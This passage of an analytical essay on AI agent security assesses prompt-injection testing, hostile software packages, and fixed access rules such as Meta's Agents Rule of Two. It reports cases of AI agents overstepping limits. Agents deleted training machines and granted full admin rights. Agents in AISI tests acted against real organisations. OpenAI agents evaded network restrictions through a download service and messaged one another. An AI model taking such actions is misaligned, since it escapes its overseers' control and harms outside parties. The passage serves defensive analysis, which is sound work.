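A more basic problem is that the formula treats the 720 attempts as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face later. An adaptive attacker learns from failures and moves towards whatever the model handles worst. The 0.4 percent bound may therefore be correct for attacks tuned to Opus 4.7 but far too low for attacks tuned to Opus 5. The two prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested show how large the gap can be. Their failure rate rose from about 1 percent to over 95 percent without any change to the defences.

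Even an adaptive test may miss a model's greatest weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but an attacker limited to one family of techniques in only 36 percent. The general attacker could also use those techniques but apparently didn't use them enough.

Unlike testers, real attackers rarely see the agent's responses, and each failed attempt might alert the victim. But these obstacles give users of a public product only limited protection, because an attacker can practise on their own copy and send the law firm only an attack that worked there.

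### Hostile software that gives the agent no instructions

When Anthropic published its test, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and gave a hostile software package as an example of what auto mode might miss. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run hostile code while Opus 5 was working in auto mode (Willison, 2026). Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that this result comes from three sets of five runs, in which the attack worked three, three and four times. These runs are enough to show that the attack is practical, but too few to estimate a general success rate.

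Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a hostile instruction. The agent made an ordinary-looking decision in an environment an attacker had prepared. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, listing malicious data, such as a hostile package or a false payment detail, separately from injected instructions.

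A model could therefore fully meet Meta's condition by refusing every injected instruction and still run an attacker's program. A fixed rule can limit the damage because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. If the sandbox blocks network access for the whole session, including every program the agent starts, the hostile code can't send anything out. Rehberger recommends this kind of confinement and advises users to keep passwords and keys where the agent can't reach them.

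The Agents Rule of Two gives no such protection if the firm treats a public package collection as trusted. A session that installs from the collection then counts as having only two of Meta's three properties and may keep its network access, so a malicious package could send out whatever the session can read.

### Harm by an agent that nobody has attacked

Meta's rule lets an agent with trusted input work unsupervised on sensitive systems, which makes sense if the only danger is hostile text.

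Anthropic describes three agent mistakes that auto mode stopped inside the company. The table rests on the assumption that the agents had read only trusted material. Its last column covers the hypothetical case in which each agent had only the rights its task needed.

| What the agent tried to do | Agents Rule of Two | Bell-LaPadula | Rights tied to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an internal report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Allowed | Refused | Refused, if the agent may upload only to that drive |
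| Stop programs across a large computing cluster and delete machines that were training models | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, if the agent may stop only its own jobs |
| Grant full administrative control when asked for read-only access to billing | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, if the agent may grant only the billing role |

Bell-LaPadula is designed for untrusted programs, so it blocks the first action whether or not an attacker prompted it. It allows the other two because they don't move secrets to a less secret level. Biba's integrity labels wouldn't help either if the firm marked both the agent and its input as trusted. For the labels to help, the firm would have to treat the agent as untrusted from the start and have someone endorse each important change.

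An agent can also choose to do something worse than a mistake. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. No outsider had directed the agent to do so, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

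Those conditions were too unusual to suggest a rate for office assistants. The agents also had open internet access and, as far as the account shows, no private data, so they were closer to Meta's research assistant than to its internal coding agent. Meta's rule would also have allowed that combination. Anthropic (2026) has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, at least three of them during cybersecurity evaluations. Resistance to injection does not help in such cases, because there is no injected instruction to refuse.

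*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that a policy should stop a prohibited action whatever caused it. The paper also addresses the objection that a capable agent will find a way round any rule. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal training and evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but the agents could still reach the internet through a shared service for downloading software, which they could also use to pass messages to one another.

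The paper reasonably blames this on an incomplete reference monitor, but the incident also weakens the case for fixed rules. A rule protects only the routes that the monitor covers, and capable agents are good at finding the others. Still, engineers can close such a gap and know that the same request will fail next time, as long as the monitor works. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted.

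### Results that would justify relaxing a rule

How much resistance is enough depends on what an attack could cost. If an agent meets N attacks a year, each succeeds with probability p, and a success costs L on average, the expected loss is

N × p × L.

Suppose the law-firm assistant reads 10,000 outside emails a year and one in 1,000 is hostile. At a success rate of 0.4 percent, those ten attacks a year would succeed about once every 25 years. The firm could accept that if a successful attack missorted an email, but perhaps not if it disclosed a client's file. The estimate fails if a determined attacker tailors an email to this assistant.

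A firm that wanted to rely on resistance for serious actions would need much larger tests. Supporting a bound of one in 100,000 on the attack success rate would take about 300,000 independent attempts without a success, more than were made in the whole public competition. The attackers would have to know the defences and adapt to the exact version on sale, and they should include skilled people as well as programs. The tests would also have to cover hostile files and software, and be repeated for each new model. Separate trials on long, difficult tasks would have to measure how often the agent does serious harm with no attacker present.

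The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for injection attacks on agents as companies deploy them. A low success rate there would be stronger evidence of resistance than another clean score on a fixed set of attacks, because contestants can adapt to what they see.

| Task | Lasting harm if the agent goes wrong | Sensible policy now |
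|---|---|---|
| Sorting email and drafting replies for a lawyer to send | A misleading summary or draft | Rely on a resistant model, with the lawyer checking important facts |
| Writing code in a sandbox with no secrets and no network | Wasted work, or bad code that a reviewer must catch | Drop approval for each command but keep the sandbox |
| Adding notes to a client's file | A false entry, which the firm can undo if it notices | Relax the rule if adaptive tests go well and the firm keeps old versions |
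| Sending a client's file to a new address, or paying a new supplier | A disclosure or payment that the firm may never reverse | Keep the fixed rule |

Better models could also change how a rule works without abolishing it. Meta says it is researching agents that could supervise sessions with all three properties. An automatic check that withstood serious adaptive attacks could take over routine approvals. The lawyer would then review only the few requests that could do lasting harm, such as sending a client's file to an address the firm has never used.
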